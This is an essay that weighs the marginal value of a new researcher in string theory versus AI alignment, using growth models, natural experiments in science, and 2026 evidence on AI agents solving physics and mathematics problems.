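In the crowding rows, the fields differ in headcount but have equal stocks of ideas. This assumption fits string theory and alignment poorly, though it might fit two new fields, one of which has suddenly become fashionable. String theory has 2.5 times the headcount of the dedicated alignment organisations, which, with a λ of 0.75, lowers the value of a newcomer by a factor of only 1.26. The two fields differ much more in accumulated research than in headcount, so depletion could matter much more than crowding.

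How much more depends on how one values new ideas. With a λ of 1 and a φ of −2, the stock of ideas, *A*, grows as the cube root of total effort. If every new idea is worth the same, this gives the ratio of 22. If every 1 per cent increase in the stock is worth the same, progress is the logarithm of *A*, which rises linearly with the logarithm of total effort, and the ratio is 100. Logarithmic returns are therefore a special case of the growth equation. Adding crowding to that case leaves the ratio at 100, provided that one field has always been a hundred times larger than the other, because crowding makes the newcomer to the large field less productive but has also slowed depletion there by the same factor.

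Growth economists can reasonably measure progress in percentages, because a 1 per cent rise in productivity makes people about 1 per cent richer whatever the starting point. Physics and alignment have no such natural unit. For two mature fields, a ratio near 100 is a reasonable first guess, since the argument from unknown difficulty, the hundred-problem example and the growth equation all give roughly that ratio from different assumptions. The guess is less reliable for a young field, so a careful comparison should also try a ratio of 10.

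### Researchers who do not stack

All of these curves imply that more people get more done in the same time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, disputes this for the central problems of his field, where he thinks the efforts of separate researchers do not add together. In *A note about differential technological development* he gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before.

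Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four of them on the long pieces and 36 on everything else. A forty-first would not shorten that time, although under any of the smooth curves that person would add some progress. Soares used the model to criticise researchers who speed up AI in exchange for some progress on alignment. If powerful AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years leaves too little time to finish the long pieces, even if all 900 years of divisible work are already done.

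He argues that general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed one person to think for years, and that fields often have to raise a new generation on slightly wrong concepts before someone finds better ones. He thinks the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds is similarly hard to divide among many people, but he does not claim this of all alignment research. Many people can easily share the work of observing how existing models behave.

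The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises the same difficulty for the growth equation. The equation implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed, yet no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell proposes that the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two, and he worries about automated research, where their number could grow very quickly. That history supports using the smooth curves for a decision about one more human researcher in an ordinary field.

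Trammell also suggests an experiment that could separate crowding from depletion, which the economists' data cannot do. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and record when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Results from AI agents might not carry over to people, who have different backgrounds and disagree more.

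Soares's readers raised several objections. One said that favouring serial work requires recognising it in advance, but researchers may need the results of divisible work to know where to spend their time. The same reader noted that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are almost uniquely serial, while engineering divides much more easily, as wartime crash programmes show. The reply was that alignment resembles theory for now because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that many engineers could contribute once they had a framework. Another reader doubted that the field needs a complete theory. If researchers can make each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next, gradual practical improvements might be enough, and many people can work on those. In a separate thread, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, the questioner accepted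 Soares's premise and asked for ways round it.

One way around this is to make several attempts at once. Suppose a researcher who spends 25 years on one of the long pieces has a 5 per cent chance of finding the right concepts. If ten people work independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and an eleventh adds 3 percentage points. Each extra researcher raises the chance of success without shortening the 25 years, and returns diminish much as they do with ordinary crowding. This works only if the researchers pursue different ideas and have enough time. An eleventh attempt at a 25-year problem adds nothing if the answer is needed within ten years.

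The model that fits a field depends first on how much of its work must happen in sequence, and for how long. It also depends on whether researchers share methods. A newcomer who can apply an accepted technique to an open case adds something without waiting for anyone, whereas one who must first decide what the question means may spend years and produce nothing others can use. Quick feedback also helps, because people whose experiments give results within days soon learn which ideas have failed and can try others, while theorists without tests may pursue the same mistake together for a decade.

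By these standards, alignment and theoretical physics each include different kinds of work. Alignment experiments on existing models have short steps and fast feedback, so the smooth curves should describe them fairly well, but the search for a theory of how minds pursue goals looks more like Soares's long pieces. String theorists get slow feedback from experiment, but they share a large body of mathematical technique, which lets thousands of them work at once. Their extra papers may still not bring a correct theory of gravity any closer, because a field can absorb people easily and still depend on one long chain of ideas. The models are therefore more useful to a student when applied to a particular line of work, since an average over the whole field may not describe either its experiments or its theory.

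### Increasing returns in very small fields

In a very small field, by contrast, each newcomer can add more than the one before. This corresponds to a λ above 1 in the growth equation. Bloom and colleagues note that the economist Michael Kremer considered this possibility because researchers benefit from one another's networks. Suppose that each researcher alone produces 1 unit a year, and that every pair who read and criticise each other's work produce another 0.1. Five people make ten pairs, so together they produce 6 units, or 1.2 each. A sixth person adds 1.5. The effect cannot last as the field grows, because nobody can keep up with hundreds of colleagues, and crowding and depletion eventually outweigh it.

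Publication data show some sign of increasing returns. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) reports that in physics, mathematics and economics, the number of papers per author rises very slightly as the number of authors grows. In one of its fits, papers increase as the 1.09th power of authors, so a field with a hundred times as many authors would publish about one and a half times as many papers per author. This is weak support for a λ above 1, because papers are a poor measure of discoveries, larger fields offer more co-authors, and all three fields are long established.

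Fixed costs are a more convincing reason. A new field may need a textbook, a data set, a journal or an employer before anyone can make much progress, and the first people to enter it spend their time supplying these. One person who proposed funding work on adaptation to extreme heat found no organisation doing it. Below some minimum size, doubling the effort may achieve almost nothing by itself. A logarithmic curve gives the first few researchers the highest value, but the fifth may achieve more than the first by using what the first four supplied.

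The value of an early entrant then depends heavily on whether others follow. The model of subproblems described above also includes recruitment, with each paper attracting new scientists and a fixed share of the field's scientists leaving every year. If each paper attracts an average of 0.1 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, recruits stay for an average of 20 years, so one paper leads to 2 research-years of further work. In a field of five people, that work may be worth more than the paper's own results. But the recruits would otherwise have worked on something else, so the early entrant should get credit only for the extra value of their working in this field instead. Alignment as a whole, with a thousand or more people in dedicated posts, is probably past this stage, but a new approach within it that only three people understand may not be.

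## What happened when fields gained or lost researchers

Returns curves describe what a field would produce with more researchers. Comparing large fields with small ones can't test these curves, because researchers tend to join fields that are already doing well. Political upheavals and the sudden deaths of researchers come closer to an experiment, because they change a field's size for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

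Comparing fields requires knowing a researcher's marginal product, which is the change in a field's total output when one person joins. Most of the results don't measure this. Suppose a newcomer writes three papers a year and colleagues write one fewer as a result. The field gains two papers a year, but an economist who looked only at the newcomer would count a gain of three, and one who looked only at the colleagues would count a loss of one.

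### Newcomers and a fixed number of posts

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, comes closest to measuring a field's total output. The Soviet state had kept its mathematicians apart from the West for decades, and the two communities had specialised in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States, which had about 29,400 active mathematicians.

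Between 1992 and 2008 the émigrés published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. To see how they affected their new colleagues, Borjas and Doran looked at how many papers Americans published before and after 1992, and compared those who had worked on typically Soviet subjects with those who had not. An American whose earlier research matched the Soviet pattern perfectly went on to publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose research was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or a third of the average American's output.

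Hardly anyone's work overlapped completely with the Soviet pattern. Among American doctoral supervisors, the average correlation with it was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 per cent. But those with a large overlap also became more likely to stop publishing, especially early in their careers. Co-writing with an émigré protected them from the fall in highly cited papers but did not increase the number of such papers they wrote.

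Some benefits would barely show up in a count of papers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had failed for 20 years to solve a problem and had asked everyone in America who might know how. When he asked a Soviet visitor, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Borjas and Doran estimated the effect on the field's total output by predicting how many papers Americans would have published without the influx and comparing this with the combined output of Americans and émigrés. They based their prediction for 1992–1999 on earlier careers, and their prediction for 1992–2008 on a model fitted to the whole period.

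| Papers per year (rounded) | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Change in the field's total | −236 | +284 |

On the longer estimate, the field gained about two papers for every three that the émigrés wrote. Because the émigrés were so productive, that is 0.84 papers a year for each of them, roughly twice the average American's output. On the shorter estimate, the total number of papers fell. Neither change is statistically significant. The 95 per cent range for the longer estimate runs from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610, which is more than the émigrés' total output, so the data are compatible with anything from no displacement to full displacement.

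The predictions are also unreliable. The shorter one was that the Americans with the least overlap would publish 901 papers a year, but they published 1,253. That error of 352 papers, for people whom the émigrés should hardly have affected, is larger than the net effect the method was meant to detect.

The main weakness of this evidence for estimating the value of one more researcher is that the number of jobs barely changed. Between 1990 and 1994, full-time faculty in doctorate-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the strongest departments shrank. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused. When the number of posts is fixed, each person hired takes a place someone else would have had, however many good problems remain. The figures therefore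 reflect replaceability, the *c* in the formula for marginal value, at least as much as diminishing returns to ideas. Multiplying the gain of two papers in three by *c* would count the same displacement twice.

Evidence from other countries supports this reading. Among the ten largest mathematical communities, losses were greater where more émigrés settled and where mathematicians competed more in international journals. These two factors account for about 80 per cent of the variation, but a close fit across only ten countries is weak evidence.

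Agarwal and Gaulé (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, also studied mathematicians, but measured each person's own output. They followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical papers later in life and 4.5 per cent more citations. Among participants with the same score, those from low-income countries were less likely than those from high-income countries to take a doctorate in mathematics, and they published 34 per cent fewer papers.

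This suggests that mathematics loses a good deal of work because some people never enter research. But participants from poorer countries who did become mathematicians may also have had worse working conditions, and those who left may have done something equally useful. Medallists' own output also doesn't show what the field would have gained, because a medallist may displace another candidate. The net gain may still be large for someone of rare ability.

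### Colleagues who lost a researcher

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law under which it dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. In *Peer Effects in Science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study how scientists affect the people around them. He compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities whose departments lost colleagues with those whose departments did not, using data from 1925 to 1938. Professors who stayed published as much as before, even when they had lost very eminent colleagues. Doctoral students did worse in departments that had lost good faculty. In an earlier version of the study, professors' output also depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, who often worked at other universities.

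These results cover only the dismissed scientists' colleagues. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* measures the output of whole departments and compares the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower for decades. Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations when a department lost 10 per cent of its buildings, but it later recovered.

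German departments' losses overstate the loss to physics as a whole, however, because many of the dismissed scientists continued working in Britain or America. Comparing German departments with one another also removes only the effects of dictatorship and war that were the same for all of them.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines what happened to the collaborators of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It matches each collaborator with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell most for those whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's. Losing a scientist with good connections to the main funding agency reduced collaborators' output no more than losing one without them, which suggests that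 collaborators depended more on the scientists' ideas than on their influence.

The average star had 47 such collaborators. A fall of 5 to 8 per cent in their output equals the work of two to four people, which the field loses in addition to the star's own work. But the stars came from the top 5 per cent of the profession, and a typical newcomer would add much less to their colleagues' output.

When a scientist dies, collaborators may publish less without the subject as a whole suffering. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 scientists who died with those of similar scientists who lived. Collaborators again published less, but the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent on average. Many of the new authors had not previously worked in the subfield, and their articles were disproportionately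 likely to be highly cited. This is surprising because researchers' work usually has less impact when they change topic, an effect known as the pivot penalty.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star scientist. They found little sign that stars themselves used grants or journals to keep others out. But fewer outsiders entered where the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

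This is nearer to a field's total than the study of collaborators, but it still falls short. The two changes are percentages of different amounts, so whether a subfield grew depends on how much of its work the collaborators had been doing. The entrants' old subfields also lost them, so biomedical research as a whole gained only the extra value of their working in the new subfield. Losing a dominant leader may also have a very different effect from gaining an ordinary researcher. Azoulay and his colleagues warned against applying the results to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams, or high-energy particle physics, with its very large ones. Theoretical physics resembles pure mathematics in having small teams.

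### Research productivity over decades

Studies of longer periods have no control group, but they can use data on whole fields. Bloom and colleagues divided each field's yearly rate of progress by its effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

The density of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. Research effort on maize rose fivefold between 1969 and 2009 on a broad measure and more than twentyfold on a narrow one, but yields did not grow any faster, and research productivity fell by 6 to 10 per cent a year. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per clinical trial in 1985 to a little over one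 in 2006. The decline was much smaller when Bloom and colleagues counted all publications instead of trials.

The annual rates of decline for chips and maize look similar, but chips made much more progress. Each doubling of chip density required only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Maize yields roughly doubled once in the forty years, while the research effort grew at least fivefold. Depletion, which φ describes in the growth equation, was therefore far milder in chips for the same proportional progress. This does not make chips the better field to join, because doubling transistor density and doubling the harvest differ in value.

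The chip figures also fit the logarithmic curve well. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, so cumulative effort doubled roughly every ten years, and density doubled about five times in each of those periods. But the industry treated the two-year doubling as a target and hired enough people to meet it. The data therefore show how many researchers it took to keep to that schedule, but not how much faster density would have risen with one more. Dividing progress by headcount gives only the average contribution per researcher.

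In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and colleagues (2025) challenged the wider interpretation. Using 46 years of data on American companies, they found that patents per researcher had increased and that the link between patents and a company's growth had stayed fairly stable, but that growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, depletion explains less of the economy-wide slowdown than Bloom and colleagues supposed. The challenge is weaker for individual fields, because transistor density, crop yields and deaths from cancer are direct measures of progress, and a company can file more patents without improving any of them.

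### Researchers' beliefs about their own productivity

Counts of papers and patents are poor measures of knowledge, and few fields have a measure as clear as transistor density. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to avoid measuring output. They asked 4,003 American professors how much salary they would give up for an extra $250,000 or $1 million of research funding over five years, or to be free of administrative duties. They also asked how much more pay the professors would want for 20 extra hours of such duties a month.

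In the simplest version of their model, each extra unit of funding lets a researcher produce α units of knowledge. If the researcher values each unit of knowledge at *p* dollars, the most they would pay for a unit of funding is *p* × α. Suppose two professors have the same salary, duties and tastes, but one would give up $20,000 a year for a grant and the other only $2,000. The first must believe they would produce ten times as much knowledge with it as the second believes they would. The full model also allows for differences in salary, working hours and preferences, and for chemists depending more on funding than philosophers do. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of funding.

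Within major fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile is an estimated 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields, and after adjusting for other differences between people, the ratio is still about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues then modelled a planner moving funding and duties between researchers without changing each major field's total funding. Output rose by about 160 per cent. Without any reallocation, the same increase would require about 40 per cent more research funding. Part of the gain arises because researchers with guaranteed money spend less time writing grant applications and more on research.

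The planner's version also reduced the spread of research budgets by about 18 per cent. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) found evidence in the same direction in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. Among 12,720 researchers in Québec, those with 10 per cent more funding published only 2 to 3 per cent more articles. This result is fragile, because the figure for natural sciences and engineering rose to about 9 per cent, close to constant returns, when they removed unusual cases. They also measured what money adds to one person's output, which may differ from what another person adds to a field.

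Bertolotti's model estimates why some fields produce more per researcher than others. Medicine produced the most, and the other major fields produced about 25 to 75 per cent as much. Researchers' own average productivity hardly differed between fields. The gaps came more from differences in resources and, above all, in how well each field matched them to its most productive researchers. If every field allocated its resources efficiently, the gaps in output would shrink by 20 to 50 per cent, and the natural and social sciences would overtake medicine.

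These figures are based on what professors expect to achieve, so someone who is ten times too confident appears ten times as productive as they are, and the planner would give that person more money. The offers were also hypothetical, and a professor who says they would give up $20,000 might refuse a real offer. Only about 3 per cent of the people who received the survey completed it, although checks on their publications, grants and answers found little sign of bias. The estimates rise with publications and citations, which suggests that the professors' beliefs have some basis. Bertolotti and colleagues treat both the spread in productivity and the gains from reallocation as plausible upper bounds.

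Even if the professors' beliefs were perfectly accurate, the study could not rank fields by their value to society. A professor's willingness to pay reflects what research is worth to the professor, including prestige, promotion and the pleasure of the work. To convert this into social value, Bertolotti and colleagues assumed that researchers in every field capture a tenth of the benefits of their work. If a discovery in one field did a thousand times as much good for the public as one in another, the model would not reflect the difference. The study can therefore help estimate *q*, a person's relative productivity, but not *V*, the value of a doubling. Bertolotti and colleagues call even their comparison of output across fields speculative.

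### A small young field

None of these researchers studied a small, fast-growing field such as AI alignment. The 336 Soviet émigrés added about 1 per cent to the American mathematics workforce. The same number would add a third to the technical staff of the dedicated alignment organisations, and the mathematics data don't show what an increase that large would do.

How far the evidence from mathematics applies here depends mostly on whether new researchers compete for a fixed number of jobs. The dedicated organisations have been increasing their technical staff by about a fifth a year, so a new researcher need not displace anyone. If an organisation creates a post because a good candidate has appeared, the field gains all of that person's work, apart from any duplication. If its funders have paid for ten posts and it has forty good applicants, it is much like a mathematics department in 1992,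 and one more applicant may add very little. A student can find out which case is closer to the truth by asking employers whether they are short of candidates or of money. For a growing field, a net gain of two-thirds of the newcomer's output, as in the longer estimate for mathematics, seems a cautious starting point, though it is very uncertain.

Experience probably matters more in a young field than in an old one. In Germany, doctoral students needed good colleagues nearby, while established professors did not. A field with many beginners and few people able to supervise them should therefore gain more from an experienced researcher than that person's own papers suggest. For the same reason, a beginner who needs a lot of supervision may at first reduce colleagues' output by more than they add.

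The evidence on star scientists suggests that what a newcomer works on also matters. A few prominent people can shape a young field's research agenda, and some may advise its funders. If outsiders hesitate to challenge them, as they did in the life sciences, a newcomer with a different approach may add more than one who follows the accepted approach. This inference is tentative because the life scientists worked in established subfields with many rival laboratories.

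The chip industry of the early 1970s is the closest to a young field in these studies. Its number of researchers grew eighteenfold over four decades while it kept up its rate of progress, although the average researcher contributed steadily less to that rate. Maize breeding, a much older field, needed far more additional effort for each proportional gain. If alignment resembles chips, it could grow many times over before its problems became much harder, but if it resembles maize, the value of joining will fall quickly as others arrive. Alignment's record is too short to show which it resembles more, and the field has no agreed measure of progress comparable to transistor density or tonnes per hectare.

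## How much sooner a result arrives when AI also does research

Acceleration is how much sooner a result arrives because of an extra researcher. It depends on who else was close to the same result. In 2026, this includes AI systems that solve some research problems within hours.

### A discovery as a change of date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would. He began with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important and didn't. Bostrom called this harsh but saw some truth in it. If somebody else would soon have solved the problem, the medallist's proof has done the world little good, however hard it was to find. A small gain in time can still be worth a great deal when people use the result at once,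 or when it supports important and urgent further work.

Bostrom then applied this to the choice of field. An intelligence far beyond the human level would be better than people at answering fundamental questions in science and philosophy, so he suggested leaving some of those questions to such successors for a while and working instead to improve the chance that humanity will have competent successors at all. He thought the world would be poorer if nobody studied string theory. In a footnote, he limited his advice to the margin, suggesting that some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where getting the answer a little sooner makes a difference.

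In *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström endorsed the argument, though he expected his colleagues to be angry. The best objection he could find was that the value of mathematics lies in ordinary humans going through the process of discovery. He thought this arbitrary, and a hopeless argument for public funding. As an amateur chess player, he enjoys grandmasters' games far more than games between stronger computer programs, but hardly anyone outside the profession can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in that way.

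One of Häggström's readers asked how anybody could know when the world will need a result. Google first ranked web pages with a method based on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Häggström agreed that such estimates are extremely hard, but answered that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty anyway. The example shows that speeding up pure mathematics can have no practical value when the result would have arrived before its first use anyway.

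Häggström noticed a puzzle when two of his friends announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day that another team announced a different proof. Suppose that without the two teams a proof would have taken ten more years, and that a second proof adds nothing. Then neither team sped up the result, because the other would have supplied it, but together they brought it forward by ten years.

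The puzzle is milder for someone deciding beforehand. If each team has an even chance of success, one team alone brings the result forward by an expected 5 years. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent, and the expected gain is 7.5 years. The second team therefore adds 2.5 years, while the average per team is 3.75. The marginal figure of 2.5 years is the relevant one for deciding whether to form the second team.

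### Rival discoverers

Scientists have often had rivals working towards the same discovery. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton also argued that many apparently solitary discoverers had rivals who dropped the work when they saw the announcement. His collection can't show what share of all discoveries would have come soon without the first discoverer, because he was looking for cases with several discoverers. The second discovery also sometimes came years after the first.

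In *Scooped!* (2020), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein observed races directly in structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared data bank before publishing. Hill and Stein used the deposit dates to identify when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing it. Teams that lost the race were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations.

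If the losing team had already deposited its structure, the answer would have been available soon anyway, so the winner sped it up only slightly. The winner still gained more prestige, so credit is a poor guide to how much sooner a team made a result available. In later work, Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that teams rushed those structures and determined them less accurately. Adding another team to such a race may therefore produce an answer slightly sooner but make it less accurate.

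Protein structures are an extreme case, however, because everyone in the field knows what the open questions are and what an answer looks like. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), an economic model of research, treats each protein as a separate question whose answer is its structure, and notes that the data bank already held more than 150,000 answers. A researcher who asks a question nobody else has thought of has fewer rivals and may produce the answer decades sooner.

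AI systems now compete with researchers to reach results first. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after word of their research spread, and of copying an approach that had taken the pair months to develop. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the two efforts were not independent, and the pair's work made the solution arrive sooner, although OpenAI received much of the credit.

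### Steady benefits and deadlines

Suppose a problem takes a fixed total of research-years to solve, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and everyone's work adds up. An extra research-year from one person leaves everyone else with one fewer to do. If 1,000 people are working on the problem when the field reaches the total, they would need a thousandth of a year to do that work, so the result arrives about nine hours sooner.

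For string theory, with 2,500 people, the gain is three and a half hours. An hour gained there also brings less progress than an hour gained in alignment. A year of work by 2,500 string theorists adds only 0.05 doublings to the 70,000 research-years already done, while a year of work by the 1,000 technical staff of the dedicated alignment organisations adds 0.26 doublings to their 5,000. The factor *s* already combines the time gained with the progress per hour, so multiplying it by the hours would count the time gained twice.

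What nine hours are worth depends on how people will use the result. If it yields a steady benefit from the day it arrives:

value = years gained × yearly benefit

A treatment that does 10 million units of good a year is worth 10,000 units more if it arrives nine hours sooner. A scientist who brings it forward by three months adds 2.5 million units. Over a century of use the treatment does a billion units of good, so crediting the scientist with all of it would overstate the contribution by a factor of 400.

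Other results are useful only if they arrive in time:

value = rise in the chance of being ready × what is at stake

Suppose that a method for controlling very capable AI helps only if it exists before someone builds the system. The method is ten years away, a billion units are at stake, and one research-year again gains nine hours. Its value then depends on when the deadline is likely to fall:

| Deadline equally likely at any time between | Chance per year around year 10 | Rise in the chance of being ready | Value in units |
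|---|---|---|---|
| now and year 20 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| years 8 and 12 | 25% | 1 in 4,000 | 250,000 |
| years 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| years 15 and 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the deadline adds as much to the value of a researcher's work as a steady benefit of 50 million units a year would. That figure is the yearly chance of the deadline multiplied by the stake. In the last two rows, the method arrives either far too late or well before the deadline, so arriving nine hours sooner makes no difference. Real arrival dates are also uncertain, so the true values are rarely exactly zero. But someone who believes that powerful AI will arrive within five years should look for alignment work that could be finished by then, and give little weight to a theory that would take ten years.

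Fundamental physics has no obvious deadline of this kind. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a physics writer's blog post, points out that a theory deeper than the present one would affect practical plans only at enormous energies or over enormous distances. Even a very powerful AI could therefore leave the question until it mattered. A reader replied that a deeper theory might predict the constants of nature or reveal new stable forms of matter, and mentioned a physicist's speculation about turning matter cheaply into antimatter. The writer conceded that nobody can rule out surprises, but saw no reason to expect these. Particles that interact very weakly are expensive to collect, and physicists have had to install instruments in kilometres of Antarctic ice just to detect some of them.

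On that view, the benefit of a deeper theory is mainly the satisfaction of understanding nature. This benefit is real, but the formula for steady benefits applies to it, so a decade's delay loses only a decade of that satisfaction.

### What AI does to acceleration in physics

If AI agents do the same work as people, they count as part of the workforce. A field whose agents do 99 times as much research as its 1,000 people has an effective workforce of 100,000. An extra research-year by a person then brings a result forward by about five minutes, instead of the nine hours it would without agents. The gain depends on the size of the workforce when the result arrives, so work done in 2026 also loses value if the result arrives in 2032 and agents are doing most of the research by then.

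Agents are already close substitutes for researchers in doing calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. One problem required finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four and solving them numerically. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for $116 in all, or $2.33 per problem. A theorist on $60,000 a year costs about a hundred times that per day.

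With web access, it failed only one problem, which required finding the equation behind a given curve and which no other model solved. The graders at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Without web access it still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

The experts had held back their important open problems, and many of the 50 problems were variations on calculations from recent papers. Chandra and colleagues say such calculations come late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists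 find dull. Chandra and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why autonomous agents had made no notable breakthroughs in theoretical physics at the time, but they present it as an impression rather than a measurement.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process. Forty-two physicists turned their own projects into 56 tasks in theoretical, computational and experimental physics. The original projects had taken about 270 days on average. An agent received a brief like the one a supervisor gives at the start of a project, and had to choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential. The best agent configuration passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Agents rarely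 failed because they didn't know enough physics or couldn't carry out the work.

A pass rate of 27 per cent on whole projects is low for an assistant working alone but high for a rival, because a team that can make ten attempts and recognise the good one doesn't need an agent that usually succeeds. Recognising the good attempt still takes expertise, which is one way agents can make a physicist more valuable.

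Suppose a physicist spends 60 per cent of the time on a project doing calculations and 40 per cent choosing the question and judging the answer. If agents take over the calculations at almost no cost, the physicist can complete 2.5 times as many projects, and one more physicist adds 2.5 times as much as before, ignoring depletion and crowding. If agents also learn to choose questions and judge answers, they no longer need the physicist, and the effective workforce can grow as far as computing power allows. The value of one more researcher can therefore rise for several years and then fall steeply.

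Physicists disagree about when that fall might come. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports on a careers session at a large physics conference in March. Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years, and that people working with AI could produce 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that physics is essentially about asking questions, and that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions while the best physicists depart from it. Yet both thought that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. A student who begins a doctorate now would have only a few years as an independent researcher before that decade ends.

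Even where AI can do the research, people may not use it. The physics writer's post responded to Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, and to the suggestion that AI might match the papers of the most admired theorists within about three years. The writer argues that even if it does, universities don't hire simply to maximise research output, and AI agents can't apply for grants. Rich enthusiasts would use their AI on subjects they had heard of, and some subfields might ban AI-written papers. Because adoption would be uneven, a physicist in an obscure subfield that nobody bothers to automate could still bring results forward by years, while one working on a famous problem might bring them forward by only a few months.

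### Mathematics, and whether understanding is the goal

In mathematics, agents can also complete the research. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions to or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its public prices. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that three contained a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one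 in eleven.

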